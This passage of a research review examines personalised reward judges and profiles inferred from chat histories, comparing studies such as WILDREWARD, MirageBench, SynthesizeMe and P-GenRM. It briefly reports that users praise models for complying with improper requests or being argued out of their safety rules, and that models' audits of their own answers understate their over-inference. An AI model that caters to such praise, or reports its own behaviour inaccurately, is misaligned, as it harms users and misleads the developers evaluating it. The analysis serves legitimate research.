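On this basis, the gap in the first row is wider than in the published figures, and the different definitions probably explain most of it. Jin and colleagues count a revised request as feedback even if the user doesn't criticise anything. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, and then how its different social classes see the practice. They class the second question as a re-attempt with feedback because it reveals a perspective the user values. Peng and colleagues' instructions require "strong and explicit evidence" of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, so the same question would probably count as neutral.

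The two models also received different information. Peng and colleagues' model was given the previous request, the answer and the follow-up. Jin and colleagues' printed prompt contains only the conversation's opening request and the current one, so GPT-4o could not check whether the answer had a fault. This may help explain why it classed 83% of messages after the fifth turn as re-attempts with feedback, since by then almost any message about the same task looks like a revision of the opening request.

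A third study, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), used an even broader definition. It labelled conversations by hand and counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as feedback. In a random sample of 34 WildChat conversations, the user's second message contained feedback in 30. The sample is tiny, and the paper's tables imply lower rates across all its labelled messages, from about a quarter to about two-thirds. Even so, estimates of how often users react to answers range from 18% to 88%.

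### From messages to labels

Peng and colleagues chose a strict definition to get clean labels for training a reward model. They sorted follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and discarded those that remained neutral. This left 186,000 answers, each labeled with how satisfied the user seemed.

WILDREWARD-8B, the larger of the two WILDREWARD models, scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore superficial style. The best of the eight conventional reward models tested scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, the best conventional model scored 95.1% and WILDREWARD-8B scored 86.0%. WILDREWARD does not use a profile, so these results show that follow-up messages contain information about what people like in general, but not that the same messages can predict one person's choices.

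Some of its labels don't reflect a user's reaction. If a message is unclear, the instructions allow gpt-oss-120b to assess the answer itself and label a good one positive and a poor one negative. Peng and colleagues also relabelled about 12,310 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised an answer to a similar message within two turns. This rule held for 90% of the 20 examples they checked. A judge trained on these labels therefore learns partly from another model's assumptions about what users thought.

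Under a broader definition of feedback, GPT-4o-mini missed most of the feedback in Liu and colleagues' 109 hand-labelled conversations. It found 35.9% of the messages with feedback, and 61.1% of the messages it flagged did contain some. Two human annotators agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.70. The model found 69.2% of the feedback in short extracts, so long conversations seem to be part of the difficulty. If a profile relied on this detector, missed complaints would leave gaps, and false alarms could lead to over-inference.

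### Praise and complaints that mislead

Praise can also mislead when it is detected correctly. Liu and colleagues studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from Chatbot Arena. In both, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random ones. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for going along with improper ones. Many of the praised LMSYS requests were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. In WildChat, however, the requests that led to praise also had the highest average quality, so it would be wrong to discard all praise.

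Complaints have the opposite problem, because some users object when a model is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3% of the final dataset. On sensitive requests, the smaller version of WILDREWARD scored the refusal higher 28.5% of the time without this correction and 90.4% of the time with it. But on harmless requests, where the helpful answer was the right one, the correction lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0%.

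Making a simulated judge better at predicting users' reactions would not solve this. If a user would praise a response for giving harmful instructions, a judge that predicted that praise perfectly would give the response a high score.

### Using what the user wrote

A thumbs-down shows that something was wrong, but in a follow-up the user may also explain what to change. Liu and colleagues tested whether this extra information helps in training. They had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that had led to negative feedback, using either the original request alone or the request and the user's feedback. They trained two small models on 20,000 replacements of one kind or the other. GPT-4 scored the results on MTBench, a set of 80 short questions, and on 500 of the longer, more complex requests in WildBench.

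| Model and source of conversations | MTBench, without → with feedback | WildBench, without → with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Vicuna-7B, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral-7B, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

Feedback raised three of the four MTBench scores and lowered all four WildBench scores. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already precise, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely. Jin and colleagues also trained on rewritten answers, and gained little until they filtered them.

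The evaluation may also be partly responsible. In a separate comparison on LMSYS conversations, Liu and colleagues had a reward model choose between the two kinds of replacement. It chose the one written with feedback 48% of the time when the feedback was in its input, but only 19% of the time when it was not. In a paper written partly as a reply to this work, Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that, in real conversations, the user's comment raised the share of faults fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. A model counted the fixes here too. The feedback therefore probably contains useful information, but a judge may undervalue it without knowing what the user asked for.

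### A fault in the answer or a matter of taste?

Much of this feedback would be useful only for the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint or correction should apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model classified 47.9% of them as applying to everyone, and a human checker judged 86% of a sample of its decisions correct. The researchers set the rest aside because they were studying improvements for all users. Their example of such feedback is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Peng and colleagues likewise treated complaints about personal taste as noise and removed them from one of their test sets.

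A simulated judge needs the feedback that these studies discard, but it is difficult to tell from one message whether a user has a lasting preference. The person who wanted vegan pasta may be vegan or may be cooking for a vegan friend. Adding "is vegan" to the profile after that one message would treat a single request as a lasting preference, the same mistake that led from Ruth's delivery note to Polish lessons.

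## How often is an inferred profile wrong about the user?

Published error rates for inferred profiles range from about one statement in ten to almost one in two. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers asked a model to write and what they counted as an error. Most checked whether the evidence supported a statement, and few asked the user whether it was true.

### Statements inferred from real conversations

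The study behind the French example, by Zhang and colleagues, is the most direct test with real chats. It defines a user attribute as a stable statement about a person that holds outside the conversation it came from, such as "user is a Java developer". Llama-3.3-70B read each user's conversations and listed attributes, with a reason and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for each. The researchers dropped attributes that scored below 0.4 and merged near-duplicates. This left 1,983 attributes for 47 WildChat users and 30 invented users from three synthetic datasets, or about 26 per user. Later stages, which concern how models use a profile, started from the WildChat users' attributes.

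Three paid annotators read each attribute alongside the conversation and the passages the model had relied on, then labelled it accepted ("makes sense"), uncertain ("maybe") or rejected ("doesn't make sense"). They flagged 22% more of the attributes from real conversations as problematic, meaning uncertain or rejected, than of those from synthetic ones. Across both kinds of conversation, they flagged 1,225 attributes, or 62%. This probably counts every attribute that at least one annotator flagged. Agreement between the annotators was low, so different annotators would have flagged somewhat different attributes.

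Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 work out the likely reason for each flag and sort the reasons into categories.

| Cause | What went wrong | Share of flagged attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | One request became a lasting trait, as when a single translation made the user a learner of French | 53.9% |
| Missing evidence | The passage did not support the statement | 20.3% |
| Task content mistaken for facts about the user | A fictional cover letter gave the user "five years of marketing experience" | 16.1% |
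| No meaning outside the task | The statement described only the job at hand | 6.0% |
| Other | | 3.7% |

These explanations of the annotators' labels come from a model, because the annotators gave only the labels. Some of the "missing evidence" may have existed elsewhere in the user's history, since GPT-5.4 saw only an excerpt.

The third cause would matter most for people who use an assistant on behalf of others. If Ruth asked for help with her nephew's job application, her profile could record his career as hers. A judge might then prefer answers written for a marketing manager.

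### Why the rates differ so much

The model in this study was instructed to be exhaustive and encouraged to infer from hints. Its confidence scale gave weakly implied statements 0.3 to 0.59, so many of them passed the cut-off of 0.4. Wang and colleagues' prompt, which excludes one-off opinions and allows the answer "unknown", would presumably produce fewer errors, though nobody has compared the two on the same conversations.

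ChatGPT's memory feature seems to be more selective. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about real users. GPT-4o compared each one with the user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One weakly supported memory was "User likes Nirvana", which ChatGPT saved after the user asked for similar bands. Two of the researchers also rated 50 of the memories and agreed with GPT-4o 93.7% of the time on average.

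The combined 9% could be too high or too low. Some memories came from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to, so it marked true statements as unsupported. But the history it searched included earlier memories, so one false memory could count as support for a later one.

Profiles are most accurate when users have described themselves. In *Wiki-Talkie* (2026), a model wrote profiles from people's own wiki user pages. One of the researchers checked 50 and found that the page supported the profile in every case, apart from isolated slips such as treating a username as a separate fact. People write user pages to tell others who they are, whereas Ruth is writing to get an invoice formula, so anything her messages reveal about her is incidental.

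Synthetic conversations can resemble the user page more than they resemble Ruth's messages. In *IP-Dialog* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025; not the WILDREWARD group), GPT-4o wrote one exchange for each attribute the invented user was supposed to have, then checked whether the attribute showed. If it did not, GPT-4o revised or replaced the exchange. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then outperformed people on the benchmark's tasks. Histories built this way contain a clue to every attribute and little else, whereas most of a real history is material from which a model should infer nothing. Error rates measured only on invented users are therefore probably too low.

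### Flagging and revising

Many of the errors seem repairable. Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a language model far smaller than the one that extracted the attributes, on their annotators' labels. Given a passage of conversation and an attribute, it predicts whether people would accept the attribute. The training penalised missed errors more heavily than false alarms, because a missed error goes into the profile, while a sound statement can remain sound after an unnecessary revision.

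On users it had not seen in training, RoBERTa caught 92.6% of the problematic attributes, and 59.1% of its flags were correct. The published figures imply that about 35 of every 100 test attributes were problematic. RoBERTa would catch about 33 of those and wrongly flag about 23 of the other 65.

Large models did worse without this training. Llama-3.3-70B, which had written the attributes, caught 23.3% of the bad ones when given the annotators' instructions and 42.5% when the prompt also described the common errors. Adding those descriptions raised GPT-5.4's rate from 47.9% to 97.3%, but it then flagged about three-quarters of all attributes, and fewer than half of its flags were correct.

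In the second step, the extracting model revised the flagged attributes. In a small study of 250 attributes, the average share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to above 90%. That is a large gain for little work, but it measures only whether the final statements are defensible. The model could revise "is learning Polish" to "once needed a delivery note in Polish", which any annotator would accept but which wouldn't help a judge predict the answers Ruth prefers. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the revised attributes helped to predict anyone's choices. They also caution that a classifier trained on their annotations may not work as well for other groups of users.

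### What models invent from three facts

The WildChat users had at least three conversations each. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) tests what models do with almost no information about a user. Its benchmark, MirageBench, has 150 invented users, each with 15 attributes such as a job, hobbies and a living situation, but the model is given only three remarks by the user. One user mentions working as a software engineer in Seattle, going rock climbing, and having a cat that knocked over the coffee.

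The model uses these remarks to write a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend trip, pick a birthday gift, and describe the user's home and main source of stress. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then extracts every claim about the user from the answers and puts it in one of four classes. The last column gives the average share across the twelve models tested.

| Class | Basis for the claim | Example | Share |
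|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The user said it | Enjoys rock climbing, from a remark about an amazing climb | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | One common-sense step from what the user said | Might be a night owl, from a remark about watching anime until 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | An association with the user's job or group | A software engineer's home has a modern, functional design | 10.5% |
| Fabricated | None | The climber wants to meet someone with a passion for adventure | 31.1% |

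Sun and colleagues count the last two classes as over-inference. The rate averaged 41.6%, ranging from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. It was 44.8% for users who fitted a stereotype and 37.0% for users who defied one, such as a kindergarten teacher who knits and deadlifts 500 pounds. Most of this gap came from fewer stereotyped claims about the second group, so an unusual fact seems to stop a model from falling back on the stereotype.

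The boundary between "reasonable" and "stereotype" is partly a matter of convention. Zhang and colleagues' annotators might well have rejected the "night owl" inference as an overgeneralisation from one night. Some of the claims that MirageBench accepts would go too far in a profile meant to hold lasting traits.

To check Claude's labels, one person classified 400 claims without seeing how Claude had labeled them. The two agreed on whether a claim was over-inference in 95% of cases. The person was slightly stricter, marking 14 claims as over-inference that Claude had accepted and accepting 6 that Claude had marked. If the same pattern held across all the claims, the average over-inference rate would be about 45.5%. Because only one person did the check, it doesn't show how far other people would agree.

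A larger problem is that several of the tasks invite invention. When the model was asked what it *thinks* the user's home looks like, 57.8% of the claims in its answers were over-inference, but a user who asks for a guess is unlikely to be misled by one. The rate was 48.2% for letters of recommendation, since a convincing letter has to mention achievements and the model had no information about any. It was 27.0% for birthday gifts, where the model could build on a stated hobby.

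The scoring also doesn't count the request as evidence. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the answer mentions that she is planning a trip, the claim counts as fabricated. Sun and colleagues defend this rule because a system has no special access to users' intentions, but they accept that it makes the rate an upper bound for such tasks. The rule is a poor fit for profiles built from chats, because chat histories consist mostly of requests.

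The models were much more careful when asked only to list what they could infer from the three facts. Claude then found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the claims incorrect. The gap between this and 41.6% is hard to interpret because the higher figure counts unsupported claims rather than incorrect ones. Writing a profile is closer to listing inferences than to writing a dating advert, so MirageBench's main figure is better evidence about what models add when they *use* a profile than when they write one. These additions could still get into the profile later if the extracting model treated the assistant's answers as evidence, but the prompts used by Wang and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues both forbid that.

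### Can a model check its own claims?

A developer who compares models by their audits of their own answers may choose the one that over-infers most. In MirageBench, each model extracted the claims from its own answers and sorted them into the same four classes. Qwen3-8B classed 13.0% of its claims as over-inference, the lowest share of any model, but Claude's labels put its share at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 reported 58.2%, while Claude found 43.1%.

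Across the twelve models, the correlation between self-reported and externally judged rates was −0.60. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they label. A lenient model calls nearly all its guesses reasonable, so its low self-reported rate reflects its standards rather than its behaviour. They present the negative correlation as exploratory, since its 95% interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06. Without two lenient models, Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, the published rates give a correlation of only −0.33. The data are fairly clear evidence that self-reports from different models are not comparable, but weaker evidence that the lowest self-report is a warning sign.

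The audit is more useful for comparing answers from the same model. When one answer's externally judged rate was above that model's median and another's was below, the model's own audit gave the worse answer the higher rate 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance. A developer could use the audit to decide which answers to check first.

### Do the errors pile up?

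A wrong statement does more harm if it stays in memory. Sun and colleagues ran a pilot in which each model kept a structured memory of a user over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's memory grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first round to 125 after the eighth. GPT-5.4-nano replaced most of its entries each round, so its memory grew only from 14.5 to 15.

The pilot used only two invented users, so its evidence is little more than anecdotal. Its prompt told the models not to remove an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it, which more or less guaranteed that the profiles would grow. Nobody checked how many of the 125 attributes lacked support. However, the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because of a contradiction, and the prompt doesn't explain this, since it allowed such removals. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional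 lifestyle" in the second round and kept it after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

### Supported is not the same as true

WildChat users are anonymous, so Zhang and colleagues' annotators could not ask them whether the attributes were true. In MirageBench, Claude had the invented users' full profiles, but Sun and colleagues told it to ignore them when choosing a class, so a guess that happened to be correct still counted as over-inference. Neither study shows how often real people would say a statement about them was wrong.

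A profile statement can be true even if it goes beyond the user's messages, and it can be false even if the messages support it. Ruth is preparing for a statistics exam, although she never mentions one. Tuesday's messages give good support for "prefers brief answers", but the statement is false on most evenings. An annotator would accept the statement about brief answers more readily, though it would do more damage in a simulated judge.

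A few studies have asked people whether inferences about them were correct, though mostly using data other than chat history. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026), users rated inferences that a system had drawn from data on their phones. They rated 48.8% completely accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate and 30.9% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. The researchers expect a large online service to do better because it would have far more data and computing power.

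Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, studied a case closer to that of a chat assistant. They built a tool that extracts facts from a person's exported ChatGPT history and draws conclusions from them. For example, a request for help with a sick-leave note might lead to the conclusion that the user feels under pressure at work. Eighteen regular users reviewed 215 such conclusions about themselves. Most found at least one that made them uncomfortable, sometimes because it was wrong or distorted. These results don't give an error rate, because correct conclusions also caused discomfort and the tool prioritized sensitive ones when choosing what to show.

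*Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (Shang, Cutrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed check. Twenty employees of one organisation exported 90 days of meeting transcripts and work messages. OpenAI's o1 model searched each person's records for examples of the traits covered by a standard questionnaire on communication style, then answered the questionnaire's 92 items on that person's behalf, on a scale from 1 to 5. The employees answered the same items without seeing the model's ratings.

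The two ratings matched exactly 23.8% of the time and differed by 1.39 points on average. If people had spread their answers evenly over the scale, a program that always answered 3 would have been off by only 1.2. The model did better at ranking each person's stronger and weaker traits, with an average correlation of 0.39. It rated people 1.69 points higher than they rated themselves on how precise and structured they were, the largest gap in that direction. One participant explained that the structure in their messages took effort and was "not really who I am". Work messages show how people present themselves to colleagues, and a history of requests to an assistant may give an equally incomplete picture.

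Missing evidence caused a different kind of error, because the system gave a trait a low rating by default when the model found no examples of it. The low rating often fit participants for anger, which they seldom showed at work. But the default may also be why the system underrated their defensiveness by 1.8 points, since people can feel defensive without showing it in writing.

Participants then reviewed the profile alongside the model's examples. In 411 reviews of individual traits, they agreed with the model 141 times, rejected its rating in favour of their own 142 times, settled on something in between 42 times and adopted the model's rating 31 times. The other 55 reviews had no clear outcome. The researchers sorted the comments by hand and warn that five to ten cases in each group could belong elsewhere.

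People changed their minds about themselves in about 18% of the reviews. One had said they didn't make others laugh much, until the examples showed otherwise. The evidence may have reminded participants of things they had forgotten, or a confident explanation with quotations may have swayed some of them. Either way, a user's first answer is an imperfect standard for judging a profile.

A further test supports the same conclusion. Participants ranked three unlabelled replies to invented workplace situations. They ranked the reply based on the inferred profile first 42.5% of the time, the one with no personal information 32.5% and the one based on their own ratings 25.0%. The inferred profile had some advantage, because only that version came with excerpts from the person's real messages. The test also used replies written in the person's name rather than an assistant's answers to that person.

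## How well does the judge predict the user's own choices?

Giving a judge the user's history usually raises its accuracy by a few percentage points. The largest gain reported in a study with real people is about ten points. A reward model trained on thousands of people's choices, with no information about the user, often predicts her choices better than a prompted judge given her history. Most of the evidence from people who chose between answers to their own requests comes from Ryan and colleagues' tests of their method, SynthesizeMe, and from later work on the benchmark they built for those tests.

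### Guessing the reason for a choice

SynthesizeMe can't work from chat logs alone. It needs preference pairs, because it checks its guesses about the user against choices she has made. Ruth's messages from Tuesday and Wednesday would not be enough, but the ten pairs on which she picked an answer would be. The method sorts them by time and uses the first half for learning, the next 20% for checking and the last 30% for the final test. For Ruth that means five, two and three pairs. It then goes through four steps:

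1. A language model reads a request and two answers from the learning pairs. It knows nothing else about the user. It explains which answer she might prefer and why, then picks one. If the pick is wrong, the program throws the explanation away.
2. The program does this ten times with random selections of learning pairs. It keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict the checking pairs.
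3. A model reads the surviving explanations and the choices they explain, and writes the profile.
4. With the profile in the prompt, the program runs another ten trials and keeps the example choices that work best on the checking pairs.

The finished judge has the profile and the example choices in its prompt when it reads a new pair.

Suppose one of Ruth's learning pairs is the question about the p-value. The model might infer that she wants a worked example and pick the long answer. Ruth picked it too, so the explanation is kept. For a question about an invoice formula, the model might infer that she wants every special case covered and pick the long answer again. Ruth picked the other answer, so that explanation is discarded. But a bad explanation can also be kept, because if the model attributes Ruth's choice of the long p-value answer to a liking for coin tosses, it still predicts her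 choice correctly.

The checking pairs are supposed to rule out explanations that fit a user's choices by chance, but many users have too few of them. The median Chatbot Arena user in the benchmark has seven preference pairs, which leaves one or two for checking. A set of explanations no better than a coin toss predicts a single pair correctly half the time, so at least one of ten such sets will almost certainly pass.

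### Results on pairs that divide the judges

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on people's votes in Chatbot Arena and on ratings from PRISM. They kept only users with at least five preference pairs, and used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests whose answers reasonable people would hardly disagree about. Then they ran five language models as judges and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed. These filters left 131 of the more than 13,000 Chatbot Arena users.

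The last filter makes the benchmark hard for reasons that have little to do with personal taste. One of the five models was Llama 3.3 70B, also the largest judge in the main experiment. The filter therefore removed many pairs that Llama would have got right without a profile, so its starting accuracy is low. The filter was also meant to remove pairs where the user had disagreed with all the models by mistake or out of mischief, but some of those may have been the most personal choices in the data.

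The table shows pairwise accuracy in percent for Llama 3.3 70B, with 95% intervals. The last three rows are for the same model fine-tuned as a reward model on everyone's choices except the test pairs.

| What the judge has to go on | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| No user data | 56.69 ± 4.05 | 54.35 ± 1.24 |
| Demographics | not available | 53.89 ± 1.24 |
| Memory list | 57.57 ± 4.05 | 54.20 ± 1.24 |
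| Profile alone | 53.70 ± 4.05 | 53.84 ± 1.25 |
| Example choices alone | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 57.76 ± 1.25 |
| Profile and example choices | 61.97 ± 3.96 | 56.99 ± 1.25 |
| Fine-tuned, no user data | 71.48 ± 5.11 | 63.50 ± 1.73 |
| Fine-tuned, with profile | 72.18 ± 5.28 | 64.03 ± 1.70 |
| Fine-tuned, with profile and example choices | 72.18 ± 5.28 | 63.44 ± 1.70 |

Example choices raised accuracy by 5.3 points on Chatbot Arena and 3.4 on PRISM. The profile alone did slightly worse than no user data on both, and adding it to the example choices did not help. The 4.4% gain on Chatbot Arena reported in the abstract is relative to the memory list. With intervals of four points either way, the true gain on Chatbot Arena could be much larger or almost zero. The advantage of example choices is fairly clear on PRISM, which has a larger test set.

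Fine-tuning on all users' choices helped far more than any information about the individual. It raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by almost 15 points, and adding profiles raised it by another 0.7. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, where 0.7 points is two pairs. Part of the 15-point gain comes from the benchmark's filter, which selects pairs that were difficult for the untuned Llama. Fine-tuning also needs thousands of choices from the same kind of people, which a developer with a new product will not have. Ryan and colleagues recommend SynthesizeMe mainly for judges that work from a prompt.

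More choices from the same user seem to help. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional preference pair from 2 to 15, and five pairs were enough for the judge to beat one with no user data. But the result for each number of pairs excludes users who had fewer, so the results for the highest numbers cover only the heaviest users. If their taste is easier to predict, some of the rise isn't due to having more examples. Nobody has tested whether the trend continues, because hardly any public dataset contains hundreds of choices by one person.

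SynthesizeMe also improved most of the other judges that Ryan and colleagues tried. Across seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and two datasets, accuracy rose in 12 of 14 cases, usually by one to three points. It fell only for the two newest and strongest models on Chatbot Arena, from 67.25% to 66.73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 68.13% to 66.37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On PRISM, the same two models improved by 1.7 and 1.3 points.

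Ryan and colleagues suspect that Google trained these models on the public Chatbot Arena data. If so, the models would have already learned what its voters like, and a profile would add little, as with the fine-tuned reward model. The drops may also be noise, since they are small and each comes from a single run. Both models scored higher with no user data than Llama 3.3 70B did with a profile and examples.

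### Profile or example choices?

The table suggests that a developer should show the judge a few of Ruth's past choices and skip the profile. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, the profile helped more than the examples. The model scored 53.70% on Chatbot Arena with no user data, 55.11% with example choices and 57.39% with a profile. When it wrote the profile using instructions that a program had optimised with the 70B model, it scored 59.15%. Adding example choices raised this to 61.62%, almost the accuracy of the 70B model.

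A large model may be able to infer what a set of choices has in common, while a small one needs the pattern stated explicitly. The PLUS results are consistent with this, since its trained summaries beat example choices with a small reward model. But the intervals are too wide to confirm it, and on PRISM the 8B model did about equally well with example choices alone (54.93%) and with the better profile alone (54.95%).

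Profiles may also perform weakly because many of them would fit almost anyone. PRISM participants wrote a sentence or two at the start about what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether these statements strongly matched the inferred profiles. With profiles by Llama 3.3 70B, it found a match for 56.1% of users. When the researchers paired each profile with a random user instead, it found a match 46–47% of the time. The profiles therefore contain some information specific to the user, but it raised the match rate by only about ten percentage points.

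The themes another program found in the Chatbot Arena profiles are just as broad. "Analytical Depth" covered 93 profiles, "Structured Information" 82 and "Curious Learner" 79, while only 8 mentioned humour. If each of the 131 users contributed one profile, seven in ten supposedly care about analytical depth. That may well be true, but it gives no new information to a judge that already favours careful answers. "Prefers step-by-step explanations in the evening and two lines at work" would be much more informative about Ruth.

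### Asking people for their reasons

SynthesizeMe infers why a user chose an answer. PERSONAJUDGE, a study that He and colleagues presented at the dialogue conference SIGDIAL in 2026, instead asked annotators to explain their choices. The 32 trained annotators made 4,200 judgments on conversations from a public Anthropic dataset, half about which answer was more helpful and half about which was more harmless. As they worked, the software recorded interface data, such as what they clicked, in what order and how long they looked at it. Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of their own session and explained each decision aloud.

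For each annotator, the researchers set aside 40 judgments as possible examples and tested the judge on another 60. The judge saw one, two, four or eight examples, with or without the reasons and the telemetry. It first predicted whether the annotator would have a preference and, if so, which answer they would prefer. The table shows the share of judgments it predicted correctly, averaged over four models and all numbers of examples. Random guessing would get 33.3% right, because "neutral" was a third option.

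| What the judge saw of the annotator | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| Past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Past judgments and telemetry | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Past judgments and spoken reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| All of these | 46.9% | 51.0% |

Spoken reasons improved the judge's predictions, and adding telemetry made them worse, even when the reasons were included. He and colleagues suggest that clicks and pauses are only loosely related to what a person thinks, and that summaries of the telemetry might work better than the raw events they used. Collecting reasons took about five times as long per item. No ordinary user would provide them in this form, although a message like Ruth's "Too long, I need two lines for an email" comes close.

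The largest gain was 9.9 points on harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given eight examples and their reasons. The same set-up gained 5.8 points on helpfulness. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried 64 combinations and picked the best by its score on the test judgments. Averaged over all the combinations, the gains were 2.8 and 1.4 points.

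The judge seems to have learned partly how often each person answers "neutral". He and colleagues compared it with a rule that always predicts an annotator's own most common label, without reading anything. The judge was 1.9 points worse than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points better on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant. If the comparison averages over all the combinations, as the other results for individual annotators do, the best set-up would probably beat the rule. But an average gain of two or three points may reflect little more than how a person tends to use the rating scale, which doesn't help a judge choose between two answers for Ruth.

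In a control experiment that used examples from a different annotator, accuracy was 2.8 points lower on harmlessness and 4.4 points lower on helpfulness. The judge was therefore learning something about the particular person, whether that was their taste or their tendency to choose "neutral".

The judge was less accurate for annotators who disagreed more with the others. On helpfulness, its accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 38.6% to 65.5%, and the correlation between accuracy and disagreement was −0.68. On harmlessness, the correlation was −0.46. This is a problem for personal judges in general, because the users who most need one are those whose tastes a general judge doesn't already predict well.

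### Borrowing from similar users

Online shops recommend products to new customers based on what similar customers bought. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, ICLR 2026) applies this idea to a reward model. This Alibaba team is separate from the group that checked attributes inferred from WildChat.

P-GenRM uses three of the user's past preference pairs and the new request to write a profile for that kind of request. It then turns the profile into a weighted list of criteria and scores each answer against the list. One user's criteria for a music recommendation gave 10 points to creativity and depth. For a question about moral responsibility, the same user's list dropped creativity and gave 15 points to philosophical engagement. Ruth could get one list for invoices and another for statistics, whereas a single profile would have to state how her preferences differ between the two.

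The training has three stages. The model first imitates evaluations that OpenAI's o3 wrote, then learns by reinforcement, and finally practises on harder pairs. In the second stage its reward is

R = 0.5 · PR + OR

where OR is 1 if the chosen answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise, and PR is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the criteria cover the user's preferences. For some users these preferences are their own statements, and for others a model has inferred them.

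To find similar users, the program turns the written preferences into lists of numbers and sorts them into 50 clusters. When a new pair arrives, P-GenRM scores each answer m times from the user's own history and n times from the histories of the most similar users in her cluster. The final score is the sum of two averages:

s = (mean of the m own scores) + (mean of the n borrowed scores)

The neighbours together thus count as much as the user, however many there are. For example, P-GenRM might use Ruth's own history to score the short answer about p-values at 0.4 and the long one at 0.6, correctly predicting that she prefers the long one. If her nearest neighbours are busy accountants, their histories might give 0.7 and 0.3. The short answer then wins by 1.1 to 0.9, so the combined prediction is wrong.

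Inferred profiles helped on average. The table shows accuracy in percent on Ryan and colleagues' benchmark. All the models are built on Llama 3.1 8B. The standard errors are about two points for Chatbot Arena and below one point for PRISM.

| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fine-tuned on everyone, no user data | 67.21 | 63.27 |
| The same with SynthesizeMe | 69.78 | 62.84 |
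| P-GenRM, one own score | 72.68 | 65.32 |
| 16 own scores | 73.87 | 66.66 |
| 32 own scores | 75.59 | 67.65 |
| 16 own and 8 borrowed scores | 75.92 | 68.06 |
| 16 own and 16 borrowed scores | 72.59 | 64.61 |
| 8 borrowed scores only | 66.90 | 57.65 |

Most of the improvement from repeated scoring does not depend on other users. Sixteen more scores from the user's own history worked almost as well as eight from her neighbours, so borrowing their scores mainly saves computation. Using too many neighbours eliminated the gain, perhaps because the ones added later were less like the user. With only neighbours' scores, P-GenRM did no better on Chatbot Arena than the reward model with no user data, and it did more than five points worse on PRISM.

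Data from similar users might help most when a user has made very few choices. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on Chatbot Arena for different numbers of preference pairs per user, apparently without scores borrowed from similar users: 59.78% with one pair, 64.62% with two, 72.68% with three and 72.50% with four. With one or two pairs, P-GenRM was less accurate than the reward model that ignores the user. The 8-point rise from two pairs to three looks oddly sharp beside SynthesizeMe's steady 0.8 points per pair. Zhang and colleagues say three is the smallest number that shows a consistent pattern, but this doesn't really explain the jump.

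P-GenRM was about as accurate for small clusters of users as for large ones. Its accuracy averaged across the 50 clusters in PRISM was 65.21%, almost the same as its overall accuracy. This doesn't contradict PERSONAJUDGE, because people in a small cluster may share a rare interest but still pick the same answers as everyone else.

### When the judge knows the right criteria

A judge can make a wrong prediction because it inferred the wrong preferences, or because it inferred the right ones but failed to identify the answer that met them. Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues released in April 2026, can separate these two errors because it lists criteria for every request. Its 2,830 questions come from real people on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, who also described in detail what they needed. A model extracted the criteria from these descriptions. In each pair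 of answers, the intended choice satisfies the criteria and the other violates them.

Gemini-3-Flash picked the intended answer 97.8% to 99.1% of the time, depending on the subject area, when its prompt included the user's true criteria. Its best result without any information about the user was 75.94%, so almost all of the difficulty on this benchmark is in finding out what the user wants.

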